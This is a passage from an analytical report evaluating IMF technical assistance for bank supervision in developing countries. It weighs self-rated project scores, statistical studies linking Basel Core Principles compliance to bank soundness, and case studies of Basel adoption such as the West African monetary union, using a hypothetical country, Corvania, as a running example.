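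Missing scores make the figure much less certain. Of the 174 projects, 69 were successful when judged by outcomes. The success rate would be about 40 percent if all the projects without an outcome score had failed, and about 64 percent if they had all succeeded. When judged by objectives, only 27 projects were known successes, and the same calculation gives a range from 16 to 88 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but managers may be less inclined to score projects that went badly, so the unscored projects may have done worse than the rest.

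Another problem is that project managers rate their own work. Donors pay for more than 60 percent of the IMF's technical assistance and training, and Lamdany warns that staff may reasonably expect high scores to attract donors' money. Managers can also alter or drop outcomes during a project. Projects in the database had about 11 outcomes on average, while completed projects with any scored outcomes had only about seven scored. Some of the unscored outcomes had presumably become irrelevant, but others may have been going badly.

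Recipients could act as a check on the managers, but they seem to have played little part. Most recipients in the 2022 survey said they had helped set outcomes and assess progress. In interviews, though, few officials knew that their project had formal indicators, and only one remembered being asked for an opinion on the scores.

Lamdany nevertheless thinks the scores may be too low, particularly for fragile states. Written accounts of projects often describe more progress than the scores show, perhaps because the original targets were too ambitious. Some of these accounts come from the same project managers, so they add little independent support. The 19 country studies by the evaluation office's team are better evidence, and they are also generally positive. In the survey, 93 percent of the heavier users of IMF help agreed that projects achieved their near-term objectives, and 90 percent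 saw a lasting effect on their institutions. These figures probably overstate success, because people who receive free help tend to speak well of it. A success rate of around half seems plausible, but the data cannot support a more exact figure or one for bank supervision alone.

The evidence on training is firmer, though it covers only what people learned. Between 2015 and 2020, more than 15,000 officials took tests before and after IMF courses, and the average score rose from 49 to 70 percent. Over 70 percent of them scored above 60 on the final test.

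By 2022 the IMF had begun to fix some of these weaknesses. It moved the ratings into the system it uses to manage budgets and staff, so that missing ones would be easier to spot. Since 2021 it has required a completion report for every project, where previously only donor-funded projects needed one. It also planned to keep a record of each project's original targets, which would show when a manager had lowered them. However, managers still rated their own projects, and many staff found the new system a burden. Some had copied targets from earlier projects without changing the dates.

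The ratings also leave a larger gap because they stop when a project ends. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF had no standard way to assess longer-term results in a country. The system therefore provides almost no evidence on the fourth test, whether reforms last once aid and pressure have ended.

### Ownership as the main driver

Lamdany and Kell et al. both conclude that success depended most on ownership, the recipients' commitment to a reform. In Albania, aid worked better in central banking and financial supervision, where the officials in charge wanted it, than in taxes and budgets, where politicians interfered. In Indonesia, inconsistent support made advice on financial supervision less effective.

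The conclusion is plausible but partly circular. Kell and colleagues acknowledge that the IMF had done little to measure ownership systematically. If evaluators infer that a government owned a reform because it carried it out, ownership will always appear to explain success. The IMF also did not require recipients to sign a project's terms of reference, so it lacked even the modest evidence of consent that FIRST's applications provide.

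In the 2006 study, Goldsbrough and colleagues also found that assessments had the most influence where governments were already committed to financial reform. These included governments that were committed because they wanted to join the European Union. Their ownership of reform came under pressure, since refusing to reform could have kept them out.

If ownership does matter most, aid succeeds mainly where officials already see a benefit in the reform. It is useful for helping a willing central bank carry out reforms, but less so for persuading an unwilling one. Willingness is not enough, however. The Democratic Republic of the Congo asked the IMF to direct aid to its FSAP recommendations and made some progress on bank regulation and risk-based supervision, but high staff turnover and a shortage of skills kept the overall effect small.

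The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that a country's record of following advice had little influence on how much aid it received. The IMF continued to help Indonesia even where the government had not acted on earlier recommendations, because it wanted to rebuild the relationship. It cut back or delayed aid for lack of progress in only two or three cases. In Cambodia in 2013, for example, it temporarily wound down help with tax collection after the government decided not to follow its advice. Donors may object to this generosity, but it is encouraging that many governments could ignore a recommendation without losing aid.

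### What loans did to the aid

According to Lamdany, technical assistance was more effective in the short run when it was linked to loan conditions, because governments carried out the advice to meet those conditions. The office's 2021 evaluation of growth and adjustment in IMF programmes found no matching benefit for the loans, as governments that received technical assistance were no more successful than others in meeting structural conditions.

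The evidence on whether results lasted is mixed. Georgia and Sri Lanka both used IMF aid heavily, had loan programmes for most of the period, and acted on the advice while the programmes ran. Georgia continued to do so afterwards, but Sri Lanka reversed some of its tax reforms and either dropped or undid a new framework of budget rules and a new central bank law. On the fourth test, Georgia's reforms look like ones the country wanted, while Sri Lanka's look more like conditions of a loan. However, most of the reversals concerned taxes and public finances, and bank supervision rules may attract less political opposition.

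Other cases are harder to interpret. Lamdany writes that aid to Albania remained effective after the loan ended, though in fewer areas, while the IMF Independent Evaluation Office groups Albania with Sri Lanka as countries where the effects generally did not last. Such disagreement within a single study shows how much these verdicts depend on judgment. Moldova lost much of the capacity that aid had built when trained staff left, and it needed the same help again. This was a failure to retain staff, and it is weak evidence of whether the government had wanted the reforms.

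The country studies of Moldova and Senegal found that loan programmes had weakened recipients' sense of ownership and made it harder for experts to act as trusted advisers. An official in Corvania, for example, might freely tell a visiting examiner which rules the central bank cannot enforce, but has reason to say less if the examiner's recommendations could become conditions of next year's loan. In the office's survey, 57 percent of aid recipients thought that integrating aid with loan programmes risked an undesirable expansion of conditions.

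The IMF issued guidelines on combining the two in April 2021, but its evaluators thought they offered too little practical advice on this problem. IMF experts told Lamdany that some officials had already responded to it by favoring weaker project milestones, so that the milestones would not turn into loan conditions. Weaker milestones are also easier to meet, so a project could earn a better score because the country was trying to avoid loan conditions.

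## Statistical studies: aid, compliance and bank soundness

Aid benefits a country through the Core Principles only if projects achieve their aims, the country's grades improve as a result, and better grades mean sounder banks. Economists have studied which projects succeed and whether highly graded countries have sounder banks, using regressions, which estimate how a result varies with one factor while holding others constant. It is harder to show that aid improves the grades.

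### Which projects achieve their aims

*When Does Capacity Development Achieve Good Outcomes?* (Bassanetti, 2021) analysed the ratings that IMF managers give their own projects. It covered 2,957 outcomes in 152 countries, from projects that began between 2013 and 2019. Only 321 of the outcomes came from completed projects. About a fifth came from the department that advises on banking and central banking, and most of the rest concerned taxes, budgets and statistics.

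Managers rated 37 percent of outcomes largely or fully achieved, and the main model counts these as successes. It relates success to country conditions and project features, controlling for subject, region, income group and starting year. Success was about seven percentage points less likely in fragile and conflict-affected states than elsewhere. Each extra percentage point of annual growth in income per person was associated with a 1.5-point higher chance of success. Projects did better if they were run through regional centres or had more of a resident adviser's time, and worse if they pursued several kinds of reform at once.

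The model explains only about 13 percent of the variation in ratings. Giving each country its own average raises this to about 20 percent, so most of the variation is probably between outcomes in the same country. Bassanetti suspects that the most important missing factor is each project's difficulty. If the IMF sends advisers to the hardest projects, the model understates how useful they are. But a government that agrees to host an adviser for years may be unusually keen on reform, which would lead the model to overstate the adviser's effect.

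Ratings were also somewhat higher in countries that successfully completed an IMF programme during the project. Bassanetti takes completion as a sign of ownership. We are less sure, because these programmes usually involve a loan, and a government may complete one mainly because it needs the money.

### The same model with more data

In an annex to Lamdany's 2022 paper, Luigi Durand repeated the analysis with data extracted ten months later, which contained 4,278 outcomes. The table compares results from a version of the model that uses all four ratings. A positive number means higher ratings were more likely, but the numbers are not percentages. An asterisk marks a result that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

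| Factor | Bassanetti | Durand, same model | Durand, without region-wide projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run through a regional centre | +0.46* | −0.04 | Positive* |
| Resident adviser's time | +0.11* | −0.07* | Positive* |
| Short-term experts' time | +0.09* | +0.06* | Negative* |
| Number of reform areas | −0.36* | +0.03 | No clear link |
| IMF programme went off track | −0.13 | −0.46* | No clear link |

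In the larger sample, the advantage of regional centres disappeared and resident advisers were associated with lower ratings. Both original findings returned when Durand removed 39 projects that served a whole region. These projects had about 48 objectives each, compared with about 20 for the others, and managers had given most of their outcomes one of the top two ratings. There is a good case for removing them, since Bassanetti's question was about aid to individual countries. Still, a finding that changes sign depending on whether 39 projects are included is weak support for paying for resident advisers. The finding that projects in fragile states received lower ratings is more reliable, because it appeared in both studies.

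Both studies use data only from projects that received aid, so they can suggest which kinds of aid work better, but not what would have happened without aid.

### Does aid improve a country's grades?

A direct test would compare how grades changed in countries that received aid for bank supervision and in countries that did not. *Strengthening Bank Regulation and Supervision* (Dordevic, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) uses grades from 47 assessments that the IMF completed between 2012 and 2019. These grades could serve for part of this test, but the paper does not match them with records of aid. It does show which weaknesses have persisted.

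Countries did fairly well on capital and liquidity. They did worst on the principle that covers the supervisor's independence and resources, and second worst on Principle 20, which covers transactions with insiders. More than half received one of the two lowest grades on Principle 20. The most common fault there was a missing or overly narrow definition of insiders, as in Corvania's law. More than 30 percent of countries fell short on handling problem loans.

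These gaps have persisted despite a good deal of aid. The IMF helps more than 70 countries a year with financial regulation and supervision, and these subjects made up 47 percent of the technical assistance from its monetary and capital markets department. The aid may still have helped, since the gaps might have been wider without it. The Basel Committee also made the principles stricter in 2012, so a country could improve its supervision and keep the same grade. The 47 percent covers the whole field, so we cannot tell how much of the aid concerned insider lending or independence.

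The pattern of weaknesses fits Downs and colleagues' view that domestic politics often matters more than capacity, though Dordevic and colleagues also found staff shortages in many countries. A foreign expert can draft a capital rule, and a central bank can often issue it without much opposition. But making a supervisor independent requires ministers to give up control over its appointments, budget and decisions, and a strict rule on insiders costs bank owners money. Wealthy countries also fall short on independence, even though they have people who can draft the law. Assessors noted that an Australian minister may issue policy directions to the bank supervisor, and that Canada's finance ministry can override its supervisor in certain areas, although neither power had yet caused a problem in practice.

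They attribute the adoption of the main post-2008 rules to wide agreement that the reforms were sound and to pressure from international monitoring. They do not include aid in that explanation, although elsewhere they say it supports reform.

### Does compliance make banks sounder?

For the Core Principles, sounder banks should be a large part of B, the country's own benefit in the earlier model.

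Podpiera (2006), in *Does Compliance with Basel Core Principles Bring Any Measurable Benefits?*, found that banks had a smaller share of bad loans in countries that complied more closely with the principles. The study covered 65 countries, 33 of them developing. It scored each country from 1 to 4 on 30 items, for a total between 30 and 120, and related the total to the share of bank loans that had gone bad between 1998 and 2002. It allowed for differences in income, growth, inflation, interest rates and exchange rates. A total ten points higher, such as one grade better on ten items, was associated with a share of bad loans about 1.7 percentage points lower. When the study compared countries' averages over the whole period, the difference was 5.2 percentage points. Banks in more compliant countries also seemed to charge slightly less for turning deposits into loans, though this result was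 less certain.

A competent government may have both good supervision and few bad loans, without one causing the other. Podpiera therefore used two broader measures, government effectiveness and control of corruption, to isolate differences in supervision. This works only if both affect bad loans solely through supervision, which we doubt. In Corvania, for example, a corrupt judge might let the chairman's son avoid repaying his loan however good the supervisor was. A statistical check for this problem gave 5.97 in the main model, just below the failure threshold of 6.0, and two simpler versions of the model failed.

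The evidence is also weaker for poor countries. When Podpiera split the sample, the link with bad loans was smaller in developing countries than in advanced and emerging economies, and the developing-country result could be due to chance.

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, used a larger sample of over 3,000 banks in 86 countries and found no reliable link between compliance and risk. This held for the overall index, for its individual components and for a measure of risk across the whole banking system. Their measure of a bank's risk was the Z-score, which shows how far returns would have to fall to wipe out the bank's capital:

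Z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of returns.

A bank that earns 1 percent of its assets a year, holds capital equal to 9 percent of them and has returns with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points scores (1 + 9) ÷ 0.5, or 20. A higher score means a safer bank.

In *Does Basel Compliance Matter for Bank Performance?*, Ayadi, Ben Naceur and colleagues (2016) asked instead how efficiently banks used their staff, funds and other inputs. Across 1,146 listed banks in 75 countries, they found no link between efficiency and compliance. In emerging and developing countries alone, banks were less efficient where countries scored higher on ongoing supervision, and more efficient where supervisors applied global standards more fully. The researchers advise caution about both findings because assessors may not grade countries consistently. Many small countries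 also have few or no listed banks.

The 2021 IMF review has the most favourable result. Dordevic and colleagues compared the Z-scores of 8,590 banks in 26 countries with grades on three principles. They report scores 93 percent higher for each extra grade on the supervisor's powers, and 100 percent higher for each extra grade on its independence and resources. But because the model uses logarithms, its coefficients imply increases of about 154 and 172 percent. Effects this large from a single grade are hard to believe.

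The sample is also less informative than its size suggests. American banks make up 69 percent of it and all share the same grades, so the 8,590 banks provide only 26 sets of grades. The main conclusions held without the American banks. But the links were much weaker for very large and foreign-owned banks, and the third principle, on how banks govern themselves, had no link with soundness across all banks. The researchers describe the results as correlations that may not be causal.

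### Why the results differ

The finding on efficiency does not contradict Podpiera's, because the studies measure different things. Tighter supervision could reduce bad loans and still make a bank less efficient, since the bank has to hire people to check its lending. The results on Z-scores are harder to reconcile. The two studies that used them covered different banks, countries and years, and the one with the positive result tested only three principles.

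Weak supervision can also make the accounts misleading. Suppose a Corvanian bank keeps renewing the loan to the chairman's son so that it never has to report a loss. Its profits look steady and its Z-score good. If a better-trained examiner forces the bank to recognise the loss, reported bad loans rise and the Z-score falls, even though supervision has improved. Podpiera acknowledges that underreporting of bad loans would hide some of the benefit of compliance. The same problem could help explain why Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found no link between compliance and bank soundness.

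The grades may also be inaccurate. Podpiera points out that such a study tests two claims at once, that good supervision matters and that the assessments measure it. A null result could mean that either is wrong. Most countries also had only one or two assessments in these years, so the studies mainly compare different countries rather than the same country before and after reform. Much of the value of supervision may also lie in preventing rare crises, which would mostly not show up in a few years of ordinary banking data.

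Ayadi and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Demirgüç-Kunt and two co-authors, which found that Moody's gave banks better ratings in countries that complied more fully with the principles on providing information. Compliance with the other principles made no difference to ratings. The better-rated banks may have been sounder, or Moody's may simply have been more comfortable rating banks it knew more about. In the second case, part of the benefit of compliance is relief from a penalty that outsiders impose on secretive banking systems, which belongs under p in the model, not B.

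For a poor country, a benefit from compliance is plausible but unproven. Whether aid can make adoption voluntary depends partly on the size of that benefit. In the earlier example, aid of 5 was enough without any penalty because B was 6, but it would not have been enough if B were 4. The studies are too imprecise for a finance minister to know which value is closer to the truth, so donors should be careful about telling officials that compliance will pay for itself.

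### How selection can mislead

Even a study that compared countries' grades with the aid they received could reach the wrong conclusion, because countries do not receive aid at random. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 40 have governments already committed to reform. Without aid, 80 percent of those 40 would improve their grades, as would 20 percent of the other 60.

Suppose that 30 of the committed governments and 10 of the others receive aid, and that it has no effect. Of the 40 aided countries, 26 improve (24 committed and 2 others), or 65 percent. Of the 60 countries without aid, 18 improve (8 committed and 10 others), or 30 percent. The aid appears to raise the chance of improvement by 35 percentage points.

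Selection can also work the other way, because the IMF gives priority to fragile states, where reform is difficult. Suppose that only 10 of the committed governments receive aid, along with 30 of the others, and that the aid does raise each recipient's chance of improving by 20 percentage points.

| Who mostly receives aid | Aided countries that improve | Unaided countries that improve | Apparent effect | True effect |
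|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments set on reform | 26 of 40 (65%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 35 points | None |
| Governments not set on reform | 22 of 40 (55%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 5 points | 20 points |

If researchers could tell which governments were committed, they could solve the problem by comparing those governments only with each other. Completing a loan programme is a poor indicator of commitment, for the reason given above. Podpiera tested for a related bias, that countries with weak supervision might avoid being assessed, and found no sign of it. But a country's decision to be assessed is separate from its decision to ask for aid.

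### A fairer comparison

A better design would compare countries that narrowly won funding with countries that narrowly missed it. Suppose a fund scores applications out of 100 and pays for those that score at least 60. A country that scored 61 and one that scored 59 both wanted help and are probably similar in other ways, so a later difference in their grades would be reasonable evidence of the aid's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The fund would have to fix the cut-off in advance, avoid raising favoured applicants' scores to get them over it, and keep records on the countries it rejected. Researchers would also need to check whether rejected countries got similar help elsewhere, for instance from an IMF regional centre.

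The main difficulty is the small number of countries. If 50 percent of rejected applicants improve anyway and aid raises this to 70 percent, we calculate that a simple comparison would need about 90 countries in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No single fund is likely to have that many applicants close to its cut-off. The IMF's stability fund could hardly use the design, because it approved follow-up for nearly every country it reviewed in its first phase.

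Funds could instead randomly choose the order in which they help equally deserving applicants. According to Bassanetti, demand for IMF assistance far exceeds what the IMF can deliver, so some countries have to wait anyway. Applicants still waiting could be compared with those already helped, and none would have to be refused permanently. Several funds could pool their results to get a larger sample.

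Researchers would also need a measure that they could collect more often than the grades, which may be ten years apart. Studies of tax aid have one, because governments count their revenue every year. Ralph Chami, Elorm Darkey and Oral Williams, whose 2021 paper Bassanetti cites, studied whether technical assistance helps countries raise more revenue. For bank supervision, a fund could ask each year how many improper insider loans examiners had found and what the supervisor had done about them. The number of loans found might rise at first because examiners were looking harder, so the supervisor's response would be the better guide.

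The study should also record which applicants had an IMF loan or were negotiating one. If countries with no loan in prospect improved, that would be better evidence that aid had enabled them to do something they wanted to do.

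## Interviews and case studies: why regulators adopted the standards

The people involved can sometimes explain why a regulator adopted a rule, which we can't learn from grades or bank accounts. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones 2020) collects case studies by fourteen researchers who interviewed more than 200 regulators, bankers, politicians and other insiders. The studies focus on Basel II and III. Countries outside the Basel Committee are free to ignore these rules, so their reasons for adopting them are especially informative.

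### Who adopted what

The book covers eleven cases in Africa, Asia and Latin America, all low- or lower-middle-income. Ten are single countries, and the other is the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share a currency and banking rules. The researchers promised their interviewees anonymity because bank regulation is politically sensitive. This probably made people more candid, but outsiders cannot check the interviewees' accounts. Officials looking back may also present a decision as their own, or blame the IMF for one that turned out badly.

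In 2015 only Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan had any components of Basel II or III in place. By January 2019 every case except Ethiopia had some. The table covers nine of the eleven. (Tanzania had eight components and Bolivia five.)

| Case | Components in place, January 2019 | Main push for adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 14 | Politicians, regulators and banks together |
| West African union | 10 | The regional central bank, under IMF pressure |
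| Rwanda | 10 | Politicians who wanted a financial hub |
| Ghana | 8 | Politicians who wanted a financial hub |
| Kenya | 7 | Politicians who wanted a financial hub |
| Nigeria | 6 | Large banks expanding abroad |
| Angola | 5 | The need to keep its banks' links with foreign finance |
| Vietnam | 3 | Regulators who had to deal with foreign supervisors |
| Ethiopia | 0 | None strong enough |

The counts are only a rough guide, because a new definition of capital and an elaborate liquidity rule each count as one component.

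Wider surveys differ on how far the rules have spread. A policy brief from the University of Oxford (2018) reports that 90 of 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee had adopted parts of Basel II by 2015 or were preparing to, and that 81 had taken steps towards Basel III. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) uses a 2016 survey of 134 countries, in which about a third of lower-middle-income countries and no low-income countries reported using Basel III. The Oxford figures also count jurisdictions that were still preparing or had adopted only a single component, which probably explains most of the gap.

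### Reputation, competition and peers

In the case studies, concern about financial risk was rarely the main reason for adoption. Politicians in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda hoped that the newest rules would impress foreign investors. Iran, which is not one of the eleven cases, had the same motive. Its central bank governor announced a quick move to the latest banking standards in January 2016, three days after economic sanctions ended.

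In Nigeria, large banks pushed for the standards because they wanted to open branches abroad and needed to reassure foreign regulators. Nigeria's regulators worried that rapid change would endanger weaker local banks. Vietnam was letting in foreign banks, and its regulators wanted a "common language" with those banks' home supervisors. Beck, Dafe and colleagues (2018), in *Basel Standards and Developing Countries*, add that regulators often admitted the flaws of Basel II and III but still called them "the gold standard" and felt strong peer pressure to adopt them.

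Foreign banks mostly adapted to local conditions and took much the same position on the rules as domestic banks. Jones and her co-authors had expected foreign banks to lobby for the rules to gain an edge over local rivals.

Other forces worked against adoption. Governments that steer bank lending towards favoured industries have little reason to adopt a framework that treats such steering as a distortion. Politicians and business families who use banks to fund their allies resist strict supervision, as Corvania's bank owners would. Small banks object to the expense, and some regulators doubt that the rules suit their country.

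Reputation is hard to place in the earlier model because it can bring either a gain or a penalty. If Ghana attracts investors who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, it gains from adoption, and nobody has threatened it. But suppose Corvania and its four neighbours all use Basel I, and investors treat them alike. Once the neighbours adopt Basel III, investors begin to wonder about Corvania, and its banks pay more to borrow. Nobody set out to punish Corvania, but each new adopter raises the penalty for countries that haven't adopted. The Oxford brief warns of an "ill-fated race to the top" among poorer countries. Aid can cover the cost of adopting the standard without reducing the penalty for not adopting it.

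Reputation also makes a request for help harder to interpret. In a 2014 World Bank survey, two in three countries said they had requested an FSAP "as a signal to the international community". These governments wanted to be assessed, but at least partly because of how it would look abroad.

### The West African monetary union

The union's members are Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea-Bissau, Mali, Niger, Senegal and Togo. Their shared central bank, known by its French initials as the BCEAO, drafts most banking rules and supplies the staff who supervise banks. A council of the members' finance ministers formally adopts the rules. In *WAEMU* and a longer chapter of Jones's book, Illy and Ouedraogo trace the reform through interviews with 38 officials, bankers and other experts.

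The region had good reason to want sound banks. In 1988 about a third of its banks were in difficulty, and borrowers would never repay about a quarter of their loans. The crisis cost the governments of Benin and Senegal about 17 percent of GDP, and Côte d'Ivoire's close to 25 percent. The union adopted part of Basel I in 1991 and its full capital ratio of 8 percent in 1999. The central bank's governor, Alassane Ouattara, who had earlier run the IMF's Africa department, played a prominent role in introducing Basel I.

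The BCEAO first moved towards Basel II in 2004, but took no concrete steps until after the Basel Committee had agreed Basel III in 2010, when the BCEAO decided to adopt both together. Work began in 2013 with technical assistance from the IMF, whose West African regional centre supported the impact studies and the drafting. In 2015 the IMF's managing director, Christine Lagarde, recommended adopting the standards. The ministers adopted the rules in June 2016, and they took effect in January 2018, with some elements phased in until 2022.

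The union's package was ambitious. According to Forvis Mazars' *Action Plan for Banks in the West African Monetary Union*, the rulebook grew from 27 pages to 156. Banks had to hold total capital of at least 9 percent of their risk-weighted assets, compared with Basel III's 8 percent before buffers. Unlike most poor countries, the union also adopted both of Basel III's liquidity ratios. The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, and the net stable funding ratio requires it to rely on stable sources of money over a longer period. But the union kept to standardised methods of calculating risk, which are simpler than letting banks use their own models.

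Hardly anyone in the region outside the central bank had pressed for this. The governments were largely passive. Most banks operated only within the region. They worried about the short timetable and the lack of trained staff but did not organise any opposition. The international banks were keener because they saw a possible advantage over their competitors, so the union is a partial exception to the book's general finding about foreign banks.

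Illy and Ouedraogo attribute the BCEAO's enthusiasm to IMF pressure and to its close ties with regulators abroad. Many of its staff had trained at the IMF. For years it was the only representative of low-income countries on the Basel Committee's consultative group. It also worked closely with the regulators of Morocco, whose banks held 29 percent of the union's banking assets. Because the BCEAO serves eight countries, no single government can easily overrule it.

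The governor, Tiémoko Meyliet Koné, gave different reasons. In *Tiémoko Meyliet Koné*, an interview with the Oxford Business Group, he said that the reform would keep the banking system resilient as banks offered more varied products and pan-African groups expanded. In another Oxford Business Group interview, he cited the lessons of recent banking crises. A governor would probably say this in public whatever his private motive, but the reasons are plausible because banks from elsewhere in Africa held about 60 percent of the region's banking assets, and a failure in one country could spread to others.

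It is therefore hard to say how voluntary the adoption was. Illy and Ouedraogo call the IMF's pressure enormous, but the central bank had started to consider Basel II nine years before the IMF's help began, so the aid did not create the central bank's interest. The answer also depends on whose choice we mean. The central bank seems to have wanted the rules, while the ministers approved them after showing little interest, and the banks had to pay for them.

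An IMF report in 2017 found that supervisors were not effectively enforcing even the less strict rules in place before the reform. The IMF (2022) was still calling for more consistent sanctions and a more independent supervisor.

### Selective adopters

Kenya's politicians also wanted to impress investors, but its central bank was more selective. It adopted the standard approach of Basel II and rejected the parts that let banks rely on their own ratings of borrowers. It also wrote liquidity requirements that are simpler than Basel III's and, according to Beck and colleagues, arguably suit Kenya's banks better. Foreign investors probably cannot tell whether a country has adopted seven components or ten, so a selective adopter may get most of the benefit to its reputation at a lower cost.

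Ethiopia had adopted none of the components by 2019, so even a poor country could refuse them all. This is only modest evidence that other countries were free to do the same, because we do not know how much the refusal reduced foreign investment in Ethiopia or raised its borrowing costs.

### Advice that went beyond the assessment

The Basel Committee has stated that a country can comply with the Core Principles, the standard that assessors normally use, without adopting the capital rules of Basel I, II or III. In 2011 the IMF, the World Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, jointly advised countries with few supervisors or limited links to world finance to prioritize the Core Principles and adopt the more advanced capital rules at their own pace.

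The Oxford researchers found that practice was less consistent. *Mind the gap* (Beck, Jones and Knaack, 2019) reports that assessors warned some poorer countries against adopting Basel II or III hastily but encouraged others to adopt them, sometimes explicitly. The West African union is the clearest example. Lagarde's recommendation contradicted what the IMF was telling other low-income countries, and even some BCEAO officials found this puzzling. The union also reversed the order set out in the joint advice. The ministers adopted Basel III six years before the IMF published its *Detailed Assessment Report* (2022), which measures the union against the Core Principles.

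This finding needs some caution because the Oxford publications all draw on one research project and do not show how many assessments encouraged the newer rules, or how strongly. Some encouragement may also have been sensible, since parts of Basel III are simple and useful. Suggesting a better definition of capital is quite different from urging a country to adopt the whole package.

Even so, inconsistent advice can push a cautious regulator towards adopting too much. Suppose Corvania's governor expects an assessment next year and does not know what the assessors will favour. Nobody is likely to criticise the governor for copying Basel III's liquidity ratios. But the governor would have to defend a simpler rule to the assessors, and then to a minister asking why Corvania has fallen short of "best practice".

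### Fitting the rules to simpler banks

Some IMF staff have argued that countries should adapt the standards more. Ferreira, Jenkinson and Wilson (2019), in *From Basel I to Basel III*, draw on their experience advising and assessing supervisors, though their views are not IMF policy. They warn that a developing country that simply copies the rules may face costs out of proportion to the benefits and regulations it struggles to enforce. They would put the Core Principles first. Because countries already tend to do well on the principle about capital, they think most should now concentrate on other principles.

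Their advice on what to adopt, and when, differs considerably from what the West African union had done three years earlier.

| Part of Basel II or III | Advice in the 2019 paper | West African union |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of capital | Adopt early, with simpler deductions | Took the Basel III definition unchanged |
| Calculation of risk | Could be improved in parts, because it is complex | Covered credit, market and operational risk in one reform |
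| Liquidity coverage ratio | Collect data and gain experience before making it binding | Adopted in the same package |
| Net stable funding ratio | Consider once the coverage ratio is working | Adopted in the same package |

The long phase-in made the union's approach less abrupt than the table suggests, but the advice on liquidity addresses a problem the union had. In many poorer countries, the only assets that count as easy to sell are cash and government bonds. A strict liquidity ratio may lead banks to buy more of their own government's debt, which leaves them exposed if the government cannot pay. Lending to governments already made up 35 percent of West African banks' loans in 2015, and IMF staff later found that the banks had few liquid assets apart from their reserves at the central bank.

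Ferreira and colleagues insist that simpler rules should not be looser. A small bank, for example, could calculate its required capital from figures already in its accounts, without paying for a new information system, and still have to hold plenty of capital. They would accept departures from the international standard only where there are clear reasons and benefits, and they expect these departures to be temporary, with countries moving closer to the standard as their financial systems develop. They want both liquidity ratios to eventually become the minimum everywhere.

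A country can probably adopt a simplified version of Basel and still get help, since the IMF's stability fund accepted such versions in the Congo and these three authors recommend them. Some regulators have also made their own changes. In the Philippines, for example, they adjusted how much capital banks must hold against loans to small firms, so that banks would have less reason to stop lending to them. There is much less evidence that a donor would pay for a rule built on principles other than Basel's.

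Adapting a rule takes more expertise than copying it, and the cost of that expertise can change which option is better. In the earlier example, without aid, the country loses 4 by adopting the full standard and 1 by adopting the plainer rule. If designing a sound plainer rule costs another 4, the loss from that option rises to 5, and a country under pressure to adopt something would do better to copy the full standard. Aid that paid for the design work would make the plainer rule the better choice again.

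### The 2024 Core Principles

The standard that assessors use has become slightly more demanding. According to the IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (2024), the new version still does not require countries to adopt Basel III in general, but it now requires every country to have a leverage ratio consistent with the Basel rules. This ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets, without adjusting for how risky they are, so it is among the easiest parts of Basel III to apply.

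The revision also turned several optional criteria into essential ones and tightened the definition of insiders in Principle 20. If Corvania had just amended its law to satisfy the old definition, it might have to amend the law again. The Basel Committee allowed no transition period, although the IMF expects many countries to need time to comply.

At the same time, the new text puts more emphasis on keeping requirements proportionate to each bank, which should help countries like Corvania. But deciding how much less to ask of a small bank takes skilled judgment, and a supervisor with few staff may be too lenient or fall back on rigid rules.

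The IMF expects the new principles to bring more requests for technical assistance. IMF and World Bank staff, who already assess and advise countries, helped revise the principles. Some supervisors may genuinely want the help, for example with cyberattacks on banks, but other requests will come from countries that were content with their supervision until the criteria changed.

Poorer countries had more say in this revision than they usually have in Basel rules. The task force that drafted it included countries from outside the Committee. During the three-month public consultation, the IMF and World Bank held eight webinars for more than 1,600 participants from over a hundred jurisdictions.

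### Does training persuade or inform?

Officials may want a standard partly because of who taught them. In *Shaping Policy Curves*, Broome and Seabrooke (2015) argue that the IMF and World Bank help create sympathetic officials inside national governments by training them. Courses give officials from different countries a common language and way of diagnosing problems, which narrows the range of solutions they consider. For example, a Corvanian official who has learned to describe a shortage of cash as a low coverage ratio may think of Basel's remedy before considering a new lending facility at the central bank.

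*The Joint Vienna Institute* (Broome, 2010) had already made a similar argument about one training centre. The IMF, the World Bank and three other international institutions founded the institute with Austria to teach officials from formerly communist countries how to run a market economy. It had trained about 23,000 people by 2010. Its founders wanted to reach junior officials as well as senior ones, so that attitudes would change as the juniors were promoted. At the opening, the IMF's managing director, Michel Camdessus, said that new institutions needed people with "new habits of mind".

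Broome argues that the courses taught one broadly free-market approach when they could have offered several. Officials might copy what they had been shown, conform because their fellow students did, or become convinced that the approach was right. He considers technical assistance more voluntary than loan conditions, because governments tend to seek it, but thinks it still constrains them when advisers offer few options.

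The study relies mainly on IMF documents, the institute's history and courses, and an interview with its director. It does not compare trained officials with untrained ones or track the decisions graduates later made, and Broome acknowledges that the institute's influence is hard to quantify. His evidence is good on what the founders intended but much weaker on how the training affected officials' beliefs.

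A simpler explanation is that the officials came to agree with their teachers because what they learned was true and useful. Economists trained in the Soviet Union often knew little about how markets work, so even a one-sided course could have taught them a great deal. Demand for places stayed high long after many of the countries had stopped depending on outside finance, which suggests that officials valued the courses for their own sake.

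Ordinary course tests cannot settle this because they mostly reward the answer the course taught. A better test would give trained and untrained officials two cases. In one, a bank is hiding insider loans and the standard remedy works well. In the other, a small country with few liquid assets is considering Basel III's liquidity ratios and would do better to start with a simpler rule. The invented figures below show what each explanation predicts.

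| Share of officials who choose the better remedy | Untrained | Trained, if they learned to judge | Trained, if they only absorbed the trainer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard remedy is better | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Simpler remedy is better | 50% | 70% | 30% |

Only the second case distinguishes between the two explanations. A fair comparison would require the institute to allocate places on oversubscribed courses by lottery, and independent experts to agree beforehand on which remedies are better. It would also help to know whether trained officials later drop parts of a standard that work badly.

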